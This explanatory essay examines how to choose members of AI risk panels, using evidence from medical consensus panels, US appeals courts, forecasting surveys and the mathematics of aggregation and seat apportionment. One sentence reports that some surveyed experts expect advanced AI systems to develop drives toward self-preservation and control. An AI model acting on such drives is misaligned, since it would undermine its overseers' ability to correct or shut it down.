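# Balancing AI risk panels by discipline, by viewpoint, or by neither

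## What is an AI risk panel, and what could it mean to balance one?

An AI risk panel is a group of experts whom a government or an international body asks to judge how dangerous artificial intelligence is or may become. Choosing the members is awkward because there are few seats and the experts disagree widely. When the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who thinks it is effectively zero.

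Those two are extremes, but opinions in the middle also vary widely. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Two researchers within that range could give estimates of 0.5% and 70%, which differ by a factor of 140. Whoever fills forty seats from such a population is following some rule, written or not, for dividing them among kinds of people.

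### Three kinds of panel

An *assessment panel* judges the state of the evidence and submits a joint report to the body that appointed it. The UN's scientific panel, for example, must produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing any. The usual model for such panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

An *advisory committee* recommends what to do. One example is the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024 and proposed the scientific panel. Recommendations involve interests as well as evidence, so a consumer group or trade association has a claim to a seat that it would not have on a body asked only what the research shows.

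Members of an *elicitation panel* give separate ratings or probabilities, which the organisers combine, so the members never have to agree on a text. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a panel of 272 experts using the Delphi method, a procedure of repeated anonymous rounds. The experts rated 24 risks and gave their reasons, then read one another's responses and could revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most eminent participant. The Forecasting Research Institute runs another elicitation panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate) in waves.

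Membership works differently in the three kinds of panel. On an elicitation panel, every answer enters the total, but the result also depends on the aggregation rule (the method that turns many judgments into one). The 1,321 answers that Kauk describes have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so an organiser can triple the headline figure by reporting the mean instead of the median, without replacing any respondents. On an assessment panel, a minority view has to remain in the text through drafting. The UN panel's first report presented a broad consensus with the notice that "no member endorses every point". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised this formula for smoothing over disagreement in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

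### How a panel gets its members

A panel's *mandate* sets its subject before any members are chosen. The UN panel's mandate leaves out military uses of AI, which weakens the case for including a specialist in autonomous weapons. While governments were negotiating that mandate, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested writing four working groups into it: capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Only the first would have dealt with loss of control over AI systems. If the groups had been the same size, about a quarter of the working-group places would have gone to people who study that danger, regardless of how many applied or how good they were.

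*Nomination* determines the pool. Governments nominate experts to the IPCC, whereas the UN held an open call for its AI panel and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominees. An open call favours people who want the job. A researcher who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly may see little point in spending three years on a panel about it, and if enough such people stay away, no later step can add them. This is a conjecture about motives, though a plausible one. In its 2024 guidance, *Preparing Membership Balance Plans*, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, tells agencies to seek out candidates by advertising through professional associations, social media and former members until the call reaches the groups likely to hold the views that the committee needs.

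*Screening* cuts the pool down. For the UN panel three UN bodies did this work, as António Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, explained. Screening rules can shift opinion on a panel without mentioning opinion. Morse and colleagues would close the main expert committee to anyone with current direct ties to industry or government, or significant indirect ones. Field asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. On those figures a ban on industry ties removes some mild skeptics. But it also removes the safety staff of AI companies, some of whom give very high estimates of the danger, and the net effect is anyone's guess. (Field's gap is itself rough: safety researchers made up only 9% of the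 sample, and most came through a single fellowship.)

Screeners could check for such effects if they knew what the candidates thought, but often they don't. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that many federal agencies did not systematically collect the information needed to determine candidates' points of view.

*Appointment* gives the list its authority. The UN Secretary-General proposed forty names and the General Assembly appointed them. An appointing body can reject a name, and it can also influence the list before receiving it, because whoever draws up the list wants it approved. US law reflects this concern. The National Academies note that a committee established by Congress needs some assurance that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest will inappropriately influence its advice.

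The last choice is the *chair and drafters*. An early draft of the UN resolution would have had the Secretary-General name two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, but the members elected their own. Morse and colleagues propose that generalists draft the main report under a norm of including "all credible positions". That norm gives a good deal of power to whoever decides which positions are credible.

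The voting rule determines how much influence each member has. Morse and colleagues propose consensus for the main report, which lets one determined member hold up a sentence. For working-group reports they propose a two-thirds majority, so a group of 15 needs ten votes to approve a report and six members can block it. In their scheme, a council of 40 states could also rewrite the experts' text with 27 votes, and any single state could attach a dissenting footnote. The UN did not adopt the council stage, and its panel's findings do not need UN approval.

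### Balanced by what?

*Disciplinary balance* divides a panel's seats among fields of study, such as computer science, law and economics, while *viewpoint balance* divides them among people with opposing positions on the question the panel must answer.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs advisory committees to the US government, requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". In practice, the phrase covers more than opinions. The General Services Administration (GSA) lists the perspectives of consumers, technical experts, the public, academia and business as examples. These groups are defined by their stake or expertise, and two people from business may disagree completely about whether AI could kill everyone. GSA also says that viewpoints need not be represented in equal numbers, so even where the law requires opposing views, it does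 not require an even split.

*Neither* covers every other ground for giving someone a seat, such as merit or nationality. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* allowed at most two members from any one country or affiliation. The UN also looked for gender balance, and appointed 19 women and 21 men. A convener could instead reserve places by sector, for companies or civil society, choose people with a track record of accurate forecasts, or draw lots among qualified candidates. Real panels mix these grounds, and the UN's criteria also included an interdisciplinary perspective. None of these grounds controls how opinion is divided on the panel.

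Balancing a panel by discipline does not ensure that it is balanced by viewpoint, or vice versa. Suppose a convener can fill a five-member panel in either of two ways to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Seat | Filled by discipline | Estimate | Filled by viewpoint | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer scientist | 20% | Machine-learning researcher | 0.1% |
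| 2 | Economist | 15% | Machine-learning researcher | 1% |
| 3 | Lawyer | 25% | Machine-learning researcher | 5% |
| 4 | Sociologist | 20% | Machine-learning researcher | 20% |
| 5 | Epidemiologist | 30% | Machine-learning researcher | 50% |

The first version has members from five fields, but nobody whose estimate is below 15%. They would probably settle on something near 20% without much argument, and a reader who saw only their job titles would take that for agreement across the sciences. The second version would have more argument, but none of its five machine-learning researchers knows how courts, hospitals or labour markets respond to a shock. If the dispute depends on whether institutions would cope, they will be settling it without the relevant expertise.

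### The positions on AI risk

Dividing seats by viewpoint requires some idea of what the viewpoints are. Three positions come up again and again.

A *concerned expert* here is one who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is likely enough to be a leading priority. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that statement, along with estimates of the chance of catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner (20%), and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic (10–25%). It concludes that avoiding extinction requires all the relevant governments and companies to agree to halt the race to build superintelligence.

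Others put *present harms* first, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud and abusive imagery. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel's report emphasized catastrophic risk and said little about the harms and inequalities of existing systems. Some evidence suggests that many researchers also put present harms first. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threat was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is limited evidence against the catastrophe-first position, because a person can worry most about disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey.

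The third position is that AI is an ordinary technology that institutions can absorb. Field found a cluster of beliefs close to this, in which AI is comparable to other software, has no goals of its own and will stop when somebody switches it off. People in an opposing cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Faith in institutions is a separate belief, held by some of LEAP's forecasters, who expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

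Placing these views on one line from "skeptic" to "concerned" and picking members from both ends can hide disagreements among the skeptics. A *skeptic* can be a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, or one who thinks the evidence for it is too weak for it to lead the agenda. Someone who puts present harms first may be a skeptic only in the second sense. The line places that person beside someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology, though the first could want strict new rules now and the second could want the government to wait.

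Many experts do not fit the line at all, so it is unclear which end they should represent on a panel. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

The estimates often cover different time spans or assume different conditions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) collects three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking them by size would be a mistake,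 since Williams might give a far lower figure for a world with regulation.

Definitions and assumptions change the figures just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So two experts who disagree only about the speed of progress could give estimates of this century's danger that differ fivefold. Speed would then be their *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

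People also split into different camps on different risks. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces disputes about extinction to different beliefs about design and emergence in complex systems, and disputes about jobs to whether theories drawn from past technologies still apply. Neither dispute involved much disagreement about moral values. A person can expect upheaval in the labour market without expecting extinction, so a panel that includes both camps on extinction may include only one on jobs.

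When experts rate many risks together, the catastrophe-first and present-harms agendas overlap. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the five risks that experts rated most severe included both dangerous AI capabilities and false information. Even assuming pragmatic mitigation, the experts gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. However, a loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction.

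### What balance is for

A convener might want balance for *accuracy*, so that the panel's conclusions are more likely to be true. This benefit is the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time for the score to be useful. Some shorter-term forecasts can be checked, such as the one LEAP's experts made of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2028, which can be compared with the FBI's figures.

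*Coverage* is a more modest aim. It means that the report does not leave out part of the subject because nobody on the panel knew about it. A panel can cover labour markets, biosecurity and discrimination and still misjudge all three.

*Legitimacy* concerns the people who must accept the report, chiefly governments, but also companies and the public. GAO held that advisory committees must be balanced and must also be seen as balanced, which are two separate requirements. Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries on their council because leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility, and that argument holds whether or not those countries' representatives know more about AI than the other members.

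The aims can conflict. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) favour broad geographic representation in a panel's decision-making bodies and working groups made up mostly of scientists. They warn that wider representation may make meaningful consensus harder to reach on a subject this uncertain and controversial. The IPCC copes with government involvement partly because it relies on a mature science, and the recent assessment they cite drew on 14,000 papers. At the time, they saw no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI that could protect a panel from political pressure.

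## Does a panel's membership change what it concludes?

The membership of a medical panel does change what it concludes, and researchers have measured by how much. They have given the same list of cases to panels with different members, or compared members of a single panel, often on the question of when an operation is worth doing. US appeals courts, which assign judges to cases at random, provide more evidence. These studies provide much clearer evidence that membership matters than about which membership gets closer to the truth. Much of the argument about the latter is mathematical.

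### Doctors rate their own procedures higher

Much of the medical evidence comes from the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. A panel of doctors, typically nine, receives a list of clinical scenarios, or *indications*, each describing a type of patient. Each member privately rates, from 1 to 9, how appropriate a procedure would be for each type. The panel then meets to discuss the ratings, and the members privately rate every indication again. Because each member's scores stay separate in both rounds, researchers can see whose ratings raised or lowered the result.

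Coulter (1995), in *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, compared two nine-member panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One mixed medical doctors with chiropractors, and the other had only chiropractors. The all-chiropractor panel rated manipulation appropriate for 33% of the indications, compared with 9% for the mixed panel, though both rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate.

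In Britain, Scott and Black (1991) used a similar procedure to study gallbladder removal. A panel of surgeons rated the operation appropriate for 29% of indications and inappropriate for 27%. A panel of mixed specialists rated it appropriate for 13% and inappropriate for 50%.

Kahan and colleagues (1996) studied five mixed panels that together rated six procedures, and grouped the members by their relation to each procedure. The table shows the percentage of indications that each group rated appropriate.

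| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Doctors in related fields | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | 58 | 45 | 23 |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47 | 39 | 31 |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| Carotid endarterectomy (clearing a neck artery) | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Cataract surgery | 53 | 54 | 40 |
| Coronary angioplasty | 36 | 42 | 27 |

Primary care doctors approved the fewest indications for all six procedures, and the doctors who perform a procedure approved the most for four of them. Kahan and colleagues measured movement toward the panel's first-round median for four procedures, and primary care doctors moved further than the other members did. They may have been learning from people who knew more, or just deferring to them. Either way, if a convener adds generalists for their independent view, the final ratings may reflect that view less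 than the convener would expect from the number of seats.

Surgeons on one European panel were keener than cardiologists on surgery, but not on intervening in general. *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) reports how 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five countries rated 842 indications for two treatments of narrowed coronary arteries: bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, and angioplasty, which cardiologists perform. Depending on the patient's condition, the surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher.

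A panel's average rating can hide disagreement between specialties. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) retrospectively compares the ratings of the three vascular surgeons on a nine-member panel on aortic aneurysm surgery with those of the other six doctors. Across 782 indications, the surgeons' average rating was 5.1 and the others' was 4.5. On the 221 indications that the panel also rated for necessity, the gap was wider, at 6.8 against 5.8. The surgeons' professional societies had issued recommendations that differed markedly from the panel's ratings, and Herrin and colleagues attribute that difference to the disagreement between the surgeons and the other doctors.

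The ratings don't show who was right. A surgeon may know better than a family doctor when surgery works, or may think too little about the alternatives.

Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, reviewed health care studies published up to 2004, including 22 that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to stress its appropriateness. People whose own work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other people were, which is relevant when AI companies' staff sit on panels that discuss rules for AI companies. There was no clear pattern by country. Among members' characteristics, Hutchings and Raine found much general evidence of an effect only for specialty. They prefer mixed panels because such panels can take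 account of a wider range of opinions, but this doesn't establish whether mixed panels reach more accurate conclusions.

### How much of the difference is luck?

Even two panels with the same mix of specialties will disagree to some extent. Until we know how much, a difference between the conclusions of a mixed panel and those of a single-specialty panel is hard to interpret.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, measured how much panels disagree even when they are chosen the same way. For each of two procedures, they drew three nine-member panels from the same list of nominated experts, with the same mix of specialties, and gave all three the same scenarios. The panels agreed 94% to 96% of the time on whether coronary revascularization (bypass surgery or angioplasty) was inappropriate, and 70% to 88% of the time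 on hysterectomy. Agreement this high can be partly due to chance. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.5 for both procedures.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of procedures judged inappropriate varied by 100% from panel to panel, so replacing nine experts with another nine from the same list could roughly double the apparent amount of unnecessary surgery. Scott and Black's two panels differed by about as much (27% against 50% inappropriate). The two measures aren't quite the same, but a single pair of panels can't rule out chance. The case for a specialty effect rests on study after study finding it in the same direction.

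Some of those studies also overstated the certainty of their results. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) point out in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* that much of the earlier research treated every rating as an independent observation. If a doctor who likes surgery rates 800 scenarios, those ratings are closer to one piece of evidence about doctors than to 800.

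Their own experiment, which is larger and better controlled, had 346 participants in 20 groups. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and the other half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Participants rated 64 scenarios about treating chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome or back pain with antidepressants or one of three kinds of talking or behavioural therapy. Individual ratings differed most by profession and only slightly by age and sex. For example, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower, relative to their group's median, than mental health professionals did.

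Yet the mix of the group had no significant overall effect on the ratings. This may be partly because the professions' preferences cancel out, since GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy lower and antidepressants higher. But Carpenter and colleagues also report that GPs in mixed groups gave ratings similar to those of GPs in GP-only groups. After discussion, members moved toward their group's median by about 0.3 points for every point that separated them from it, but they didn't adopt the other profession's outlook. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, analysed the 16 groups that met in person and found that the mixed ones disagreed no more than the GP-only ones.

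The same research programme compared those 16 groups' ratings with the published research on the treatments, an outside check that most panel studies lack. Ratings and research agreed in 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when a group had received a literature review, and also when it consisted only of GPs. This single experiment on three poorly understood conditions is not enough to conclude that mixing professions makes panels worse, but it is some evidence against the claim that mixing makes them more accurate.

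### Panels that agree before they meet

Opinions on the medical panels varied only because the members' professions did. Other studies have sorted people by opinion. *Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) called it a striking but largely neglected regularity.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) put 63 Colorado citizens into groups, each drawn from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

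Discussion doesn't always polarize groups. Sunstein noted that the groups convened by James Fishkin, who runs structured public deliberations, do not systematically polarize, and he attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue. At one such event, according to Colorado Politics (2026), support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin's participants had both balanced materials and people from the other party in the room, so it's unclear from the contrast with Boulder and Colorado Springs which of the two matters more. Members of an assessment panel also work from evidence, but they choose much of the evidence they show one another.

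Federal appeals court decisions are about as close to an experiment as real decisions get, because three judges, chosen at random within a circuit (a regional court), hear each case. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004) examined 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 individual votes, mostly in politically contested areas of law. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a proxy for the judge's politics.

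| Panel | Share of rulings that were liberal |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |

Two judges on a three-judge panel can decide a case without the third. Even so, liberal rulings were 11 points less common on panels with two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee than on all-Democratic panels. They were only 5 points more common on panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee than on all-Republican panels.

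Judges' colleagues affected their votes about as much as party did. In the areas where party predicted votes, Republican appointees voted liberal 30% of the time when they sat with two other Republican appointees and 44% of the time when they sat with two Democratic appointees. Democratic appointees voted liberal 63% of the time with two other Democratic appointees and 45% of the time with two Republican appointees. Outnumbered judges from both parties therefore voted liberal at nearly the same rate.

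The pattern has exceptions. In criminal appeals, disputes over the government taking private property, and challenges to Congress's power over commerce, the appointing party did not predict votes. In abortion and death penalty cases it did, but the other judges on the panel did not affect votes. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that judges apparently vote their convictions on those two subjects.

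It's less clear why colleagues matter elsewhere. An outnumbered judge may be persuaded, or may privately disagree but decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble. A lone judge from the other party may also act as a whistleblower when the majority is about to depart from existing law. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The wider court matters too. *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* found that in sex discrimination cases, judges on mixed panels voted differently depending on where the circuit as a whole stood. An AI panel also has an outside audience, which its members may have in mind as they write.

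### When does a dissenter improve an average?

Judges' votes have no answer key, so the court studies can't show whether mixed panels decide better. Advocates of diverse panels often turn to a piece of algebra called the *diversity prediction theorem*. It applies when a group's answer is the mean of its members' estimates:

(group mean − true value)² = average of (each estimate − true value)² − average of (each estimate − group mean)²

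The left side is the group's squared error. On the right, the first term is the individuals' average squared error, and the second is the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree.

If three members estimate 10, 20 and 60 and the true value is 20, their mean is 30 and the group's squared error is 10², or 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average 566.7. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 100 and 900, which average 466.7. The group's squared error equals the first average minus the second (566.7 − 466.7 = 100), and this holds for any set of numbers.

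More disagreement is sure to reduce the group's error only if the average individual error stays the same, and a new member changes both. Suppose a fourth person joins and estimates 80. The variance rises from 466.7 to 818.8, so by this measure the group is far more diverse. But the average individual error rises from 566.7 to 1,325. The group's mean is now 42.5, more than twice the true value, and its squared error has risen from 100 to 506.3.

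If the newcomer says 0 instead, the mean falls to 22.5 and the group does much better, even though the newcomer is off by 20. A newcomer who said 30 would be off by only 10 but would leave the mean unchanged. So the less accurate person can be the more useful addition, provided their error runs in the opposite direction from the group's. In this example, any estimate from 0 to 30 helps or does no harm, and any estimate above 30 makes the group less accurate.

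But we can say this only because we know that the true value is 20. If it were 40, the person who said 80 would have reduced the group's error from 10 to 2.5. A convener who doesn't yet know the true value can't use the theorem to choose which dissenter to seat.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, adds that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the equation. A group is exactly right if every member is, but it may still be badly wrong if its members disagree enormously. The theorem also covers only the mean of the members' estimates. The median of 10, 20 and 60 is 20, which happens to be exactly right, and there is no formula for a text the members agree on.

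### Forty members can count as two

Averaging panel members' estimates works because individual errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when members make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained in the same places or rely on the same few papers.

Suppose that the members' errors are of similar typical size, with variance s². If the errors are independent, the mean of n estimates has an error variance of s²/n. If the average correlation between any two members' errors is r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. A panel of n members is then only as good as a smaller number of independent ones, which is

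n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of 40, the size of the UN's, is equivalent to about eight independent members (40/4.9) if the correlation between members is a modest 0.1, and to about two (40/20.5) if it is 0.5.

Adding seats barely helps. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent members, where r is the correlation between members' errors, so the limit is ten at a correlation of 0.1. At that correlation, doubling the panel from 40 to 80 would raise the equivalent number from about eight to nine, while keeping 40 members and halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise it to nearly 14. This is the best mathematical argument for variety on a panel, specifically variety in the mistakes members make. Forty people with different job titles who all learned about AI risk from the same three reports might make very similar mistakes.

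### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. Page's *Making the Difference* extends the claim to prediction. The reasoning is plausible, since the best problem solvers may all think alike and get stuck in the same place, while a more varied group has someone who can see the next step.

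Hong and Page ran a simulation in which simple algorithms searched for the highest of 2,000 values. Ten algorithms picked at random from 6,840 possible ones did better as a team than the ten that had scored best alone. They also offered a theorem, which assumes that no algorithm always finds the best answer by itself, but that wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other algorithm can make progress.

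In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both. The theorem is false as stated because it needs the further assumption that no two candidate answers are equally good. Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six algorithms, with unlimited copies of each. A random draw of 50 will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the answer. If you instead draw 10,000 and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of the single best algorithm, which do no better than one copy. So the theorem compares a "diverse" team that has every algorithm, including the best, with an "able" team that has only copies of the best, which is not a choice any employer or government faces.

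Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should have done best, but teams built for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson instead credits randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search.

Romaniega lists replies to Thompson, mostly defending the simulation, and then criticises the theorem further. Removing the clones and using assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic produces a theorem of the same form with the opposite conclusion, that ability beats diversity. Romaniega still counts diversity as one important factor in good decisions. The original result then supports only the largely uncontroversial claim that a team benefits from a member who can make progress where the others are stuck.

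A more basic problem is that a panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no shared test of which answer is better. Hong and Page's problem solvers all score answers in the same way, so when one finds a better answer, the rest accept it. But if one panelist proposes 2% when the others said 20%, the others can't check whether the new estimate is closer to the truth.

### What carries over to AI

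People's work probably predicts their ratings on AI risk panels as it does on medical panels, and perhaps more strongly. The surgeons and cardiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study were at most 1.22 points apart on a nine-point scale. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers and industry staff were two points apart on a five-point scale, and even half that gap would be large compared with the medical one.

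The reasons for the gap may differ too. Few people become surgeons because of a prior opinion about aneurysms, but many AI safety researchers presumably chose their field because they already thought AI was dangerous, while people who dismissed that idea chose other work. Adding a safety researcher to a panel therefore tends to add an opinion along with the expertise. Changing each discipline's share of seats on an elicitation panel then shifts the pooled estimate, even if no panelist changes their mind.

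It is harder to guess whether members would persuade each other. Judges moved toward their colleagues' positions in affirmative action cases but not in abortion cases. Experts who have argued in public for years about whether AI could kill everyone may behave more like judges in abortion cases. If so, a mixed panel would split or produce a vague text, while a one-sided panel would reach a clear conclusion that its membership had largely determined in advance.

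The arguments about accuracy don't apply well to AI risk panels, because they depend on knowing the panelists' errors. Researchers could compare the GPs' ratings with published trials, but they have nothing similar to compare with estimates of catastrophe by 2100. They therefore can't directly calculate r for that question or tell whether a panel's average is too high or too low. A convener who adds a skeptic to a worried panel, or a worried expert to a skeptical one, is guessing which way the average is wrong. Skill at shorter-term forecasts can be checked, but it may not extend to forecasts of extinction.

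The effect of chance in selecting members, however, can be measured before any outcome is known. Shekelle and colleagues did this by giving the same questions to several panels selected in the same way. The UN had enough applicants, by number alone, to fill 65 panels. Running even two, separately and on the same evidence, would be informative. If one put the danger at 2% and the other at 20%, governments would know that each estimate depended in good part on which members were chosen.

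## How would seats be divided by discipline, and what would that achieve?

To divide a panel's seats by discipline, a convener lists the fields, decides what each field's share should be proportional to, turns the shares into whole seats and assigns each candidate to a field. Turning shares into seats is arithmetic, but the other steps require judgment, and those judgments largely determine which field dominates before anyone has looked at a candidate.

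### From shares to seats

Suppose a panel has 40 seats and recognises five fields. Computer scientists make up 70% of the relevant researchers, social scientists 12%, people in law and policy 8%, humanities scholars 6% and economists 4%. (These shares are invented.) Multiplying a field's share by 40 gives its *quota*, which usually isn't a whole number. Under the *largest remainders* method, which some countries use to share parliamentary seats among parties, each field first gets as many seats as the whole number in its quota. The leftover seats go one each to the fields with the largest fractions.

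| Field | Share | Quota | Whole seats | Final seats | Seats under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 70% | 28.0 | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| Social science | 12% | 4.8 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Law and policy | 8% | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Humanities | 6% | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Economics | 4% | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The whole-number parts of the fields' shares fill 38 seats, and the last two go to the fields with the largest remainders, social science (0.8) and economics (0.6). The humanities have 50% more people than economics, but both fields get two seats.

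Merging or splitting fields makes little difference to a proportional result. If the convener merges economics into social science, the combined quota is 6.4. The humanities' quota of 2.4 has the same fraction, so the two fields tie for the one leftover seat, and the merged field gets six or seven seats, compared with seven for the separate fields. If the convener instead splits social science into sociology, psychology and political science, at 4% each, those three fields and economics each have a quota of 1.6 and tie for three leftover seats. The three new fields then get five or six seats in total, compared with five for social science as a single field.

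Under equal shares, the same choices greatly affect how many seats each discipline gets. Merging economics into social science leaves four fields with 10 seats each, so the two together fall from 16 seats to 10. Splitting computer science into machine learning, security, robotics and human–computer interaction makes eight fields with 5 seats each, so computer scientists go from 8 seats to 20. This rule therefore gives people who want more seats for their own field a reason to argue that it is really several fields.

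Assigning candidates to fields is difficult. Someone with a physics doctorate who builds language models and writes about regulation could plausibly count toward several quotas. Saeri and colleagues screened experts for two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions, then let them say which risks they knew about. That works for an anonymous survey, but candidates for contested panel seats will notice which field has the fewest applicants per seat and describe themselves accordingly. The convener should therefore decide, before seeing any names, whether to classify candidates by doctorate, publications or current job.

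### Proportional to what?

The most obvious basis for dividing seats is the *number of researchers* in each discipline, but that number depends on how they are counted. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found 165,226 people who had written 43,325 articles in four AI-related categories of computer science. The list included social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply AI tools in other fields. A convener who counted them all as computer scientists would give computer science extra seats. A headcount also favours fields that employ many people to build AI, whether or not those people study its risks.

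Allocating seats by *volume of literature* has similar problems. Climate research is an example. Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A topography of climate change research*, mapped about 400,000 publications and put 65.9% in the natural sciences, 26.1% in engineering and technology, 10.3% in the agricultural sciences, 10.1% in the social sciences, 1.9% in medicine and 0.9% in the humanities. The total is 115%, presumably because some papers count under more than one discipline. If the shares are scaled to 100% and 40 seats are allocated by largest remainders, the natural sciences get 23, engineering 9, agriculture 4, social science 3, medicine 1 and the humanities none. Agriculture gets one more seat than social science because its share of the literature is 0.2 percentage points larger.

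Publication counts also measure past research, so they can miss new fields. Research on biochar, a charcoal that can store carbon in soil, was absent from the climate literature until about 2007 and then grew quickly. A panel that allotted its seats by an earlier count would have had no place for it. Seats on an AI panel could become outdated sooner, because AI research moves faster.

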